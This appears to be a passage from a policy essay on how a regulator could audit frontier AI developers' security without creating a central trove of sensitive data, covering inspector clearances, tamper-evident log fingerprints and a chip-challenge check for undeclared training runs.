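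Civilian oversight is still possible, since many important checks require no secret intelligence. An inspector without a clearance could count the copies of a model, check whether the system refuses an export with only one approval, or measure outbound traffic. A small cleared team could do the harder work of designing the simulated attacks and telling the inspectors which weaknesses matter most. RAND's mandatory regime divides the work in a similar way, with a civilian institute in charge and testers from the NSA or CISA.

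Intelligence agencies might be reluctant to lend scarce experts to a regulator. But a programme for ten companies would need far fewer experts than one for 80,000 contractors, and protecting frontier models from foreign states is close to the agencies' existing work. Paying enough to attract good engineers may be harder, because AI developers are competing for the same people.

### A store of security data worth stealing

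An overseer that receives every developer's security plans, scan results and incident reports has a list of the whole industry's weak points, which any foreign state that wanted model weights would try to steal.

Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing their security data to a spy. On average, the spy would get half a set per year. If the overseer also kept copies of all ten sets in one place, with the same 5% chance of theft, the average would double to one. The spy would also have a 5% chance of getting all ten sets at once, which would be almost impossible if they had to steal each set separately.

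The overseer could avoid much of this risk by leaving the data with the developers. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read material on the premises. These limits protect the material but make it harder for auditors to check their conclusions later or compare developers. A dishonest developer could also change its logs between visits.

A fairly simple method could prevent most such changes. Each day the developer could send the overseer a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would change if anyone edited even one entry. Inspectors could then read the logs on site and confirm that they still matched the fingerprints. A thief who stole the fingerprints would learn nothing useful. The method wouldn't catch entries that were false when the developer recorded them, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with other evidence.

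Belfield describes another check that reveals very little, only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The technique is meant to find secret training runs rather than stolen weights, but it shows that an overseer can sometimes verify a claim without collecting the sensitive data behind it.

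The overseer would still need some central records. For example, it would have to compare developers' reports to notice that the same attacker had probed three of them in one month. It could keep those reports on an isolated network and delete detailed scan results once the developer had fixed the weaknesses. The danger of pooling data is a good reason to limit what the overseer stores, but not what its inspectors can see.
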